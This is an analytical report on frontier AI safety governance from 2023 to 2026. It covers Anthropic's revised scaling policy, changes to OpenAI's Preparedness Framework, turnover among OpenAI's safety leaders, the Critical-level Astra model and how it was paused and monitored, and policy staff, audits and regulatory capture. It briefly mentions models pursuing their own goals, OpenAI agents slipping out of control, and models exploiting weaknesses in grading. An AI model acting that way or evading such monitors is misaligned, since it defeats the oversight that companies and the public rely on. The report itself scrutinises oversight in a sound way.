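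On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. Passing the threshold would have required the company to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic conceded that it was becoming harder to rule out that the threshold had been reached, and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and removed the duty to explain. The February decision is unlikely to have caused this change, since a rewrite of that size must have been in preparation for some time, but the change removed a requirement just as the company was getting close to triggering it.

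Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and no company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. The highest security standard proposed by RAND, an American research institute, would probably need help from national security agencies.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor and can't yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The second is when every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Anthropic has not promised to wait in the more likely case, where several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances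 too, but it alone would decide.

GovAI's analysts disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause under the old policy, which already had an escape clause, and that a very burdensome rule gave it a reason to deny that a model had passed the threshold. They preferred an honest weaker promise to a strong one the company would not keep. They also acknowledged that many people had taken the pause commitment as binding, that Anthropic had not corrected them, and that some now trusted its other promises less.

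So far Anthropic has carried out important parts of the new version. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October it met a goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, nearly three months early, though it had set the goal and judged the result itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is also planning a policy on how fast AI development should go.

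Anthropic's central promise, an implied commitment to pause, lasted 29 months, even though the same founders led the company throughout. Anthropic announced the change and gave reasons, whereas the public learned from anonymous insiders that OpenAI had fallen short of its 20% computing pledge. Continuity among the founders may have helped make Anthropic more open, but its rules are a simpler explanation. Its policy requires the board to approve any change and the company to publish it by the day it takes effect. OpenAI had attached no such rule to its pledge.

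## OpenAI's senior safety posts, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's computing pledge came without rules for checking whether the company kept it. The company's other large safety promise of 2023, the Preparedness Framework, had many such rules and a team to run the tests. Three people have led that team since then, but the post was vacant for most of 2025 and appears to be vacant again. The framework is still in force, although OpenAI removed several of its promises in 2025.

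### Three heads of preparedness

| Holder | In the post | Earlier employer | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | 2023 to July 2024 | MIT | Research on AI reasoning at OpenAI |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to March 2025 | Facebook and LinkedIn | Intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI |
| Nobody | March 2025 to February 2026 | | |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February 2026 to that summer | Anthropic | Work on self-improving AI at OpenAI |

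Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, told a Senate forum that the Preparedness team was driving the company's work on catastrophic risk. Seven months later, OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning without announcing it publicly. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, quotes one anonymous former senior employee who found the move alarming because Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Nothing public connects the move to a dispute.

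Candela had worked with Bakalar on Facebook's fairness research. At OpenAI he led the team while Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, managed its daily operations. He stepped down in March 2025, and outsiders learned of it three weeks later from his LinkedIn page. He wrote there that he had become "an intern" because he missed hands-on work, having last contributed code 11 years earlier. OpenAI told Obsolete that he had been closely involved in preparing the framework's second version, which it published the day after his post.

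The company did not replace him at first. It spread preparedness work across several teams and put the Safety Advisory Group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, in charge of all safety governance. The group was responsible for the decisions, but OpenAI did not publish its membership, and no one person was publicly responsible for the tests. Even insiders could find this confusing. A former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised."

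In December 2025 Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness and warned applicants that the job would be stressful. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*, named Mądry as the previous head and left out Candela. If a business reporter could miss eight months of the post's history, a member of the public was unlikely to work out whom to ask about the framework.

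OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead AI safety, and he held the post for about six months. Leike and Schulman had moved in the opposite direction, from OpenAI to Anthropic. Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro wrote that there was a lot of work to do and "not much time to do it".

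In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but confirmed that Scandinaro no longer led it (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The team's leaders now report to Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, and Scandinaro works on the implications of AI that improves itself. OpenAI does not seem to have named a new head of preparedness.

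All three heads moved to other work inside OpenAI rather than to a competitor, so a successor can still ask them why a rule exists or how a test went wrong. But none of them is still responsible for the framework, and for long periods they had no successor.

### From test result to decision

The current version of the framework dates from April 2025. It works in five steps:

1. OpenAI chooses which abilities to track. An ability qualifies if it could plausibly cause severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability, the danger must be new compared with existing tools, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to prevent once it starts.
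2. Staff run automated tests on each new frontier model. They use a version that almost never refuses a request, along with the best available tools, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it.
3. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and judges whether the model has reached a level called High or a more dangerous one called Critical. If the results are unclear, it can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or tests by outside experts.
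4. For a model that has reached either level, staff write a second report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each one, and how well those safeguards work.
5. The group recommends going ahead, testing further or adding protection, and the chief executive decides, subject to the board.

OpenAI tracks three abilities:

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
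| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | Helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a threat from start to finish without people |
| Cyberattacks | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
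| Self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, for example by making about 20 weeks of 2024's progress in four weeks, for several months |

A High model needs strong security against theft and, in biology and cyber, safeguards against misuse before its release. A High model is dangerous mainly in the hands of the public, but a Critical model could do great damage from inside the laboratory, for instance by attacking OpenAI's own systems, so it needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.

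In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would make a Critical model safe enough, and it promised to "halt further development" of any such model until it had. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, pointed out this gap at the time.

The framework also depends on which models OpenAI counts as covered. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The next day OpenAI promised to continue publishing its preparedness findings with each frontier model.

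### What the second version dropped

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contained more promises about how the company would check itself:

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous development | Continue developing a model only if safeguards keep its risk below Critical | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Outside checks | Independent third parties audit the test results | Third parties test a model if OpenAI thinks it necessary and feasible |
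| Reports to the board | The preparedness team sends one every month | The board can ask for reports |
| Emergency drills | At least one a year | No longer a priority |
| Persuasion | A tracked danger, with its own levels | Outside the framework |

OpenAI retained the promise to limit development but changed how it would decide that a model was safe enough. Under the first version, staff would repeat the tests with the safeguards switched on and see whether the risk level had fallen. OpenAI later called this approach flawed, fairly, because a test of the model can't measure protections outside it, such as monitoring accounts and banning the people who misuse them. But somebody else can check the result of a repeated test, whereas the new version relies more on the advisory group's judgement that the safeguards are sufficient.

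Dropping the monthly report was probably the more serious loss. The first version entitled the board to documents it hadn't asked for, whereas now the board has to know enough about a problem to request a report on it. The new version also assigns no tasks to the preparedness team, so OpenAI could break up the team or leave it without a head and still comply with it.

OpenAI said it was replacing the drills with continuous attempts to defeat its safeguards. These attempts are useful, but they test the technology rather than the staff. A company that often changes its safety leaders particularly needs drills, which test, among other things, whether staff know who can stop a training run at three in the morning.

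Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall that the company had updated the framework but accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The first version promised tests on models specially trained for a dangerous task, such as bioengineering. The second mentions such training only as an example of what to do when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. OpenAI's list of key changes includes the drills but not the audits, the monthly reports or these tests.

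A new exception also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that manipulation did not fit the definition of severe harm and was better handled through usage rules and investigations of misuse. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it was meeting new legal requirements in California and the European Union. That document covers "harmful manipulation", so OpenAI seems to have returned to the subject because of regulation, after dropping it voluntarily.

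Turnover in the post explains little of how the framework changed. The framework stayed the same when Candela replaced Mądry. Candela then helped prepare the version that dropped the audits and monthly reports, so his departure did not cause their removal. OpenAI did not revise the framework when Scandinaro arrived or when he moved on.

### Astra and the promise to halt

OpenAI's promise about Critical models first applied to a real case within days of the reported end of the preparedness team. Early in August 2026, tests of an unfinished model called Astra showed a large improvement in programming and hacking. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. It told the public the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*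 (2026) adds that the company informed the White House voluntarily.

OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for its weights. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold.

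The company also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity at each step as it writes, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI models to investigate. The most serious alerts go to safety, security and research staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

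These steps were expensive, and they are good evidence that the framework can affect what OpenAI does. They are weaker evidence about the framework alone, because OpenAI also attributed the slowdown to the July attack on Hugging Face, which had already led it to suspend some research. Astra had no part in that attack, but OpenAI had just lost control of its agents and had every reason to be careful with Astra, which was better at hacking than they were.

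It is also debatable whether OpenAI halted development as it had promised. Some training and testing of Astra continued throughout, under the new controls. OpenAI could reply that in early August it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, and that it specified the necessary controls as soon as the question came up. On a stricter reading, it should have stopped all development of Astra until it had a complete standard for Critical models. The framework gives detailed examples only for High models, so OpenAI was writing the standard while applying it.

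In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI had said in August that it would revise the framework, but no third version appears to have followed. It then released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* lists stricter isolation and stronger protections against misuse and harmful actions by the model. The framework allows such a release if the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI has still not published a standard for the Critical level that outsiders could compare them with.

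The 2023 version included a fictional example of almost the same situation. In it, the preparedness team forecasts that a model will reach the Critical level for cyberattacks in six months. The team warns the advisory group, the chief executive agrees to stop training, and outside auditors confirm that the safeguards work before development goes further. In reality, OpenAI had a few days' warning. The first version had made forecasting one of the team's jobs, though an intact team with a permanent head might not have seen the danger any earlier.

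Both August announcements are signed "OpenAI", and neither mentions the advisory group or names the person who made the decision. OpenAI gave the public a prompt explanation, which it did not do for the computing pledge, but it is unclear who could have imposed a consequence if the company had carried on as before. California requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but that rule may not cover all of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements, and has put the parts that concern regulators in the separate document of May 2026. If the promise to halt is one of the extra practices, the state might not be able to enforce it.

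### From Weng to Heidecke to an interim head

The head of safety systems has a broader job than the head of preparedness, covering both the methods OpenAI uses to make its models behave well and the tests for dangerous abilities. Lilian Weng led OpenAI's safety work until November 2024, then joined Thinking Machines Lab, Murati's start-up. She has reportedly since returned to OpenAI to research self-improving AI instead of resuming her old post.

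Weng, Mądry and Schulman were founding members of the safety committee that the board set up in May 2024. Eleven months later, none of them had a safety post at OpenAI. Of the committee's original staff members, only the head of security and the chief scientist still had the same or similar jobs.

Johannes Heidecke, Weng's successor, had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that Heidecke left in July 2026 after a reorganisation that put the safety teams under Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously head of alignment, took the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Jain filled Heidecke's role while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement. It was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

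WIRED, which first reported the news, did not say whether Heidecke left because of the reorganisation. He may have objected to it, or OpenAI may have planned it knowing he was leaving. His next job is not publicly known.

Agarwal also left in July, according to Axios. Within about a month, OpenAI lost its head of safety systems and a former chair of the advisory group, and moved its head of preparedness to other work. The framework requires the advisory group to oversee it "in partnership with the safety organization leader". When the Astra results arrived, that leader was temporary and had been in the post for about four weeks.

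### Users in distress and the company's mission

Two other people left OpenAI after doing safety work that the framework barely covers. Andrea Vallone led research on how ChatGPT should respond to people in emotional distress and moved to Anthropic in January 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* lists her among several people who had recently left, some after disagreements over resources and research priorities. It is unclear whether she left over such a disagreement.

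OpenAI had strong reasons to continue Vallone's work. Rogelberg reports that the company was facing several wrongful-death lawsuits and that a New York Times investigation had found nearly 50 cases of people having a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations. It changed how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, appointed an eight-person council to advise on users' wellbeing, and later offered grants for outside research. When Vallone's departure became known, the company said her team would report to Heidecke until it found a replacement. Heidecke has since left too, and it is not clear from public information who leads the research now.

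The work has continued in some form, but it has no equivalent of the High and Critical levels. The framework's definition of severe harm does not cover a chatbot that worsens one person's crisis at a time, because that does not kill or gravely injure thousands at once. In the framework, OpenAI says only that it continues to study its models' effects on emotional wellbeing. The advertisement for a head of preparedness partly concerned mental health, so Scandinaro took on that responsibility, but under the framework, his main rulebook, he had no threshold to apply and no power to delay a release.

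Joshua Achiam's work was even harder to define. In September 2024 Altman put him in charge of a new "mission alignment" team, to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The company disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became chief futurist. He resigned in July, four days before the news about Heidecke, according to Gizmodo.

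Unlike the preparedness team, Achiam's team had no published tests or deadlines that could show whether it was succeeding, so closing it broke no specific promise. OpenAI no longer has a team whose main job is to remind the rest of the company of its mission, and outsiders would struggle to show what difference that has made.

### Safety staff among researchers or apart from them

In a memo that WIRED saw, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the merger of safety and research by writing that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and had much less time between releases. The Financial Times had reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, although the company disputed that it had become less rigorous. Like Meta in 2023, Chen wanted safety staff closer to development so they could act sooner.

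Astra strengthens this argument. The danger appeared during development, and some of OpenAI's remedies were changes to training, such as rewarding models for honesty about their own actions and penalising attempts to exploit weaknesses in the grading. Only people who control the training runs can make such changes. Glaese also came from alignment research, so OpenAI did not put a product manager in charge of its safety teams.

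The main objection is that Jain reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen, whose job is to produce better models. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a commentary on Heidecke's exit, treats this structure as more important than the number of departures. Under the framework, a finding that a model is Critical can stop part of Chen's programme. Test results are often ambiguous, and even without falsifying anything, staff may interpret them more generously if their manager's manager is waiting for the model.

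The merged organisation's cautious choice in August, made on incomplete evidence, counts against this worry. But it came a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when another failure would have been especially embarrassing. A better test would be a decision made on equally uncertain evidence, with a competitor ahead and little public attention.

A separate team is also easier for outsiders to watch, because they can see who leads it and notice when it closes. When a company spreads the same work across research groups, the work can shrink without any announcement, and people can end up disagreeing about whether it exists at all, as happened with the preparedness team.

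The two kinds of work probably need different arrangements. People who build safeguards should sit with the researchers, because both groups have to change the same systems. People who measure how dangerous a model is also need access to the researchers, but they should be able to report to someone who does not depend on the model's success. Similarly, risk managers at banks work close to the traders, while internal auditors report to the board. The preparedness team's monthly report to the board, under OpenAI's first framework, was a start on such an arrangement, and the company could bring it back without undoing the merger.

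## Policy leaders who left OpenAI, and those who joined it

Policy leaders do much of their work in public, through testimony, essays and interviews, whereas the people who run OpenAI's danger tests report mainly to colleagues. Outsiders can therefore compare what policy leaders said before and after changing employer. If a position changed, the person may have been speaking for the old employer before, may be speaking for the new one now, or may have learned something. Jack Clark and Miles Brundage left OpenAI's policy staff, and Dean Ball joined the company from Washington in July 2026. No public information suggests that any of their jobs at OpenAI included the power to block a release.

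### Clark and Brundage on holding back GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but at first withheld the full version. According to Fortune (2025), it cited "concerns about malicious applications", then released part of the model and, months later, the rest.

Clark was a reporter at Bloomberg News before he joined OpenAI in 2016 and became its policy director, according to Sizzltek's *Jack Clark (AI policy expert)*. He left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. In June 2024 he wrote an essay looking back at the GPT-2 decision. *GPT-2 five years later*, by the programmer Willison (2024), quotes him comparing AI forecasts to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right. Willison noted that training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 by then.

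Clark also concluded that in policy "a little goes a long way", in a passage that Burget (2024) reproduces in *GPT2, Five Years On*. He now preferred to argue for a few ideas that would be good in any future, rather than bet on one designed for a particular danger. He added that proposals built around risk tend to give governments powers they will not hand back.

This was a real change, because OpenAI had acted on a specific forecast of misuse in 2019, and five years later Clark, its former policy director, distrusted such forecasts. His new job may have contributed, since Anthropic would be subject to whatever powers regulators received. But experience explains the change at least as well, because the harms that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 had been slow to arrive. Clark was still concerned about AI's dangers. In 2023 he urged the United Nations Security Council to support ways of testing AI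 systems for misuse and safety flaws, which fits his preference for measures that are useful however AI develops.

Since then it has become harder to separate Clark's views from Anthropic's. In early 2025 he said that "myself and @AnthropicAI" would be "more forthright" about how fast powerful AI was coming. In *Politico*, a blog post about an interview with Clark, Willison wrote that he usually ignored such predictions from companies that were raising money and trying to influence American policy, but took Clark more seriously because of his long-running AI newsletter. The reputation Clark had built under his own name was therefore helping his employer's message.

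By September 2026 Clark was Anthropic's head of public benefit. *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026) reports why he thinks companies find it hard to slow down. Bakalar had said much the same at Swarthmore while she worked for OpenAI. Clark's view also matched Anthropic's policy, which seven months earlier had dropped its implied promise to pause alone. *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) put his wealth at an estimated $23.3 billion after the company's stock-market flotation. Clark has pledged 80% of his shares to charity, but he can revoke the pledge. He has a large financial interest in how governments treat Anthropic, whether or not it influences him.

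Brundage had worked on the GPT-2 release too. He led policy research at OpenAI and left in October 2024, saying he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. Five months later, OpenAI published a new account of its approach to safety. According to Fortune, the company now thought its concerns about GPT-2 had been overblown. It put some of the blame on safety researchers and policy staff who had expected human-level AI to arrive in one sudden leap.

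Brundage accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. He argued that releasing GPT-2 in stages had been an early example of the gradual approach the company now recommended. He was defending OpenAI's 2019 position against its 2025 position, so on this issue the company had changed more than he had. He was also defending his own work, which gave him a reason not to change his mind.

### Brundage's plan for outside audits

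Brundage now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits of AI companies. In 2020, while at OpenAI, he was lead author of a paper on how AI developers could back up their claims. The paper recommended a task force on outside auditing. OpenAI promised independent audits in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, when Brundage still worked there, and dropped that promise six months after he left. There is no public evidence that his departure led to the change.

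Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts check a company's claims about safety and security, using information that the public can't see. The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- people misusing a model, for example for cyberattacks
- a model doing harm that nobody intended
- theft of models or users' data
- social harms, such as addiction to chatbots or help with self-harm

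Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models, because poor decisions and weak security can cause harm even if a model never reaches the public. They could interview staff and read internal records, including those showing how the company divides its computing power. With that access, an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI was giving its Superalignment team the 20% of computing power it had promised.

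Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend the first for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The first level matches the best current practice, in which outsiders still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and take less on trust. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so even a successful audit today would leave some room for a company to mislead its auditor.

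To keep auditors independent, companies would have to disclose financial ties and could not shop around for a friendly auditor. People moving from AI companies to auditing, or the reverse, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. A new body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as an existing body does for the accountants who audit American listed companies.

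Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period, but they also want the number of auditors to grow quickly, and many of the people who know how a frontier company works have worked at one. A long cooling-off period would keep these people out of auditing just when the field needs them, while a short one would do little to stop an auditor from going easy on a company that might soon offer them a job.

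In Bovens's terms, an auditor could question a company and judge its conduct, but somebody else would have to impose any consequences. Under the proposal, full reports would go to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Insurers and government buyers could also demand audits, giving companies a commercial reason to accept them.

### Ball's move from Washington to OpenAI

Ball became known for Hyperdimensional, his newsletter on AI policy. He then spent part of 2025 at the White House, where, he writes in *Biography*, he was the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan. He moved to OpenAI from a think tank. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) gives his start date as 6 July.

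Dean Ball's new team at OpenAI, Strategic Futures, works on the company's public policy and internal governance. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) described him as a vocal critic of the industry and the government. Ball told Axios that frontier companies were a new kind of institution and that he wanted to help shape them. He reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, according to 徐's *OpenAI权力洗牌* (roughly, "OpenAI reshuffles power", 2026). 徐 treats Ball's arrival and Joshua Achiam's resignation, which came days apart, as a turn from safety towards lobbying, but bases this on unnamed observers.

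The clearest before-and-after comparison concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter because the developer publishes the weights. In late 2024, Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *On Civilizational Triumph* that America had set the world's software standards partly by giving software away, and should do the same with AI. He warned that a ban on the most advanced open models would leave AI "controlled exclusively by the largest corporations on Earth". He also thought that companies with closed models might have an economic interest in persuading the government to impose such a ban.

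In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Ball, who had joined OpenAI about two weeks earlier, wrote on X that open-weight models were "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI down. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, he also argued that a world dominated by them could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape".

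The investor Martin Casado called the remark about slowing AI down "a stupid thing to say", according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, wrote that the leading closed companies wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Ball had voiced the same suspicion in 2024.

Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a researcher's commentary on the release, explains the economics behind Ball's claim. If customers can get a strong model cheaply, companies that sell closed models can't charge as much for them. They then have less profit to spend on the next model, and investors value them less, so progress slows. The researcher accepts this reasoning but welcomes the slowdown, because society would have more time to adapt and the leading companies would have less power.

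Ball's two positions are compatible, since someone can believe that open models slow investment and still oppose banning them. Interconnects described him as personally supportive of open models. But his emphasis had clearly changed. In 2024 he worried about a few corporations controlling AI, and in the 2026 post he worried about open models dominating. The later worry suits OpenAI, which earns its money from closed models.

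Other things had also changed. Ball had wanted American companies to lead in open models, and now the strongest one was Chinese. Models had also become far more capable, and in 2024 he had written that they might one day be too dangerous to release openly. He had only recently joined OpenAI when he wrote the post, but he had known for at least a month that he was going there. His public statements don't show which of these mattered most.

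OpenAI's conduct suggests that Ball was not stating the company's position. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July, argues that open-source software gave generations of American engineers a shared foundation of knowledge. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 signatory companies and lists OpenAI as a later signatory. The letter is much closer to Ball's 2024 essay than to the 2026 post, and OpenAI may have signed partly to limit the damage from that post. Anthropic did not sign, but said it had never wanted a ban.

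In August, OpenAI gave Ball's team a blog. Ball (2026) wrote in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that the blog's posts would convey their authors' views, "not OpenAI organizational positions". He also wrote there that no company or small group of companies should control the economy, a concern he also had in 2024, though he rejected radical decentralisation as a cure for everything.

The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) covers a lecture in which Ball attacked the AI industry for assuming that machines will inevitably take over running companies and governments. OpenAI published the text in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with the same kind of disclaimer. The company evidently lets him criticise the industry, at least in general terms.

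This arrangement leaves Ball free to explore ideas in public, and OpenAI benefits from his reputation without committing itself to those ideas. A lawmaker who likes one of his proposals cannot hold the company to it. OpenAI signed the letter on open weights in its own name, so that letter is a better guide to what the company should answer for.

Outside audits may provide a clearer test of Ball's independence. He co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) with many others, and had advised AVERI. Co-writing the paper did not commit him to every claim in it, but if OpenAI ever opposes the kind of audit the paper describes, outsiders will be able to see whether he still supports such audits.

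### How large company policy teams are

Most policy staff are far less visible than Clark, Brundage or Ball. They write position papers, commission studies and polls, build relationships with outside groups, and advise product teams on what might cause political trouble. They generally don't speak to officials directly, so companies don't have to list them in American lobbying records.

Hall and Sun (2026), in *Investing in Political Expertise*, counted policy staff at American companies using LinkedIn profiles of about 100 million workers, gathered by the data firm Revelio Labs. Searching job titles for words such as "policy" and "government" produced 1.56 million possible policy jobs, which was far too many because the search also caught people such as government contract managers.

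Hall and Sun then used GPT-4 to classify more than 40,000 job advertisements as policy jobs or not, based on the duties described. They classified 500 of the advertisements themselves, and GPT-4's answers matched theirs in 95.8% of cases. From these results they estimated how likely each job title was to mean policy work, allowing for industry, company size and year.

They arrived at about 259,000 policy workers, or 167,000 without staff who handle only regulatory compliance, compared with about 13,000 lobbyists. The average company in the Fortune 100, the hundred largest in the United States by revenue, had about 52 policy staff and 18 lobbyists:

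| Company | Policy staff | Lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| Abbott Laboratories | 327 | 22 |
| Meta | 126 | 64 |
| Amazon | 77 | 43 |
| Fortune 100 average | 52 | 18 |

Abbott, which makes medical products, has the largest team, followed by three drug companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the 25 largest. The figures are averages over several years, so they probably understate current team sizes. Among the Fortune 100, the average team grew from about 40 people in 2010 to nearly 70 by the end of the data.

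Hall and Sun warn that they don't know how policy staff spend their time, so a team of 126 may do less political work than its size suggests. Their count could also be too low if policy staff tend to avoid LinkedIn.

Fewer than 2% of policy staff had worked in state or federal government, compared with nearly 70% of lobbyists. Ball's route from the White House to a company's policy staff is therefore unusual.

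### Former officials in AI companies

In August 2026 the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence on government, counted more than 100 senior staff from Joe Biden's administration who had gone to work in the AI industry. The group is openly hostile to some of the people it tracks. Its profile of Ball, for example, appears in a series called *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

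The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) uses a method that is likely to produce a high count of officials with AI ties. Researchers searched for former officials who worked for AI companies or sat on their boards, then checked their careers against biographies and government records. They counted chip makers, consultancies, lobbying groups and investment firms with large stakes in AI, as well as developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

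The tracker does not show what share of Biden's senior staff this represents, or how many went into banking or medicine. Being on the list also doesn't mean that someone does political work. The project acknowledges that the Trump administration pushed some career officials out of government, but argues they could have found jobs elsewhere. The count is good evidence that many such moves happen, but it can't show whether AI companies hire more former officials than other industries of their size.

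### The argument about capture

Critics worry that these moves help companies to control the people who regulate them, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Officials who come from an industry, or hope to work in it, may sympathise too readily with its problems and then write lenient rules or enforce them weakly, which harms the public. Critics cite the example of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became an adviser to the AI company Mistral and a shareholder in it.

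*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists such moves among 27 methods of influence, along with lobbying, political donations and sponsorship of research. It reports 249 instances of these methods in 100 news articles. Ten involved officials with conflicting private roles: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, the official owned part of a company while in office.

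Conflicting roles appeared in 24% of the 25 articles from a collection chosen for its relevance to capture, but in only 5% of the 75 sampled from Reuters, so the frequency depends heavily on the choice of articles. The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately, and before they discussed their answers, they had chosen exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35 articles, they had not agreed on any method.

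Birhane and colleagues did not aim to measure how much capture occurs. A member of the team says in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* that they cannot show that attempts at capture cause citizens to lose power, though the first "seems to hint at" the second.

The main defense of moves between government and AI companies is that each needs people who understand the other. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, call some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable", because regulators often lack technical knowledge. They count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest. By this definition, a former official's new job is not capture in itself.

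Ball's case shows how demanding that test is. He drafted the AI Action Plan a year before he joined OpenAI, and the plan encouraged open-weight models, which compete with OpenAI's main products. A critic might suspect that he had a future employer in mind, but that part of the plan, at least, is hard to see as a favour to OpenAI.

Wei and colleagues also interviewed 17 AI policy experts, whose answers suggest that individuals changing jobs may not be the main problem. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda by deciding which dangers people discuss and which standards they use, and thirteen mentioned direct advocacy. Hiring from government was not among the four methods the experts named most often. The policy teams that Hall and Sun counted do most of the agenda-setting, and the public sees much less of that work than of a well-known official's change of job.

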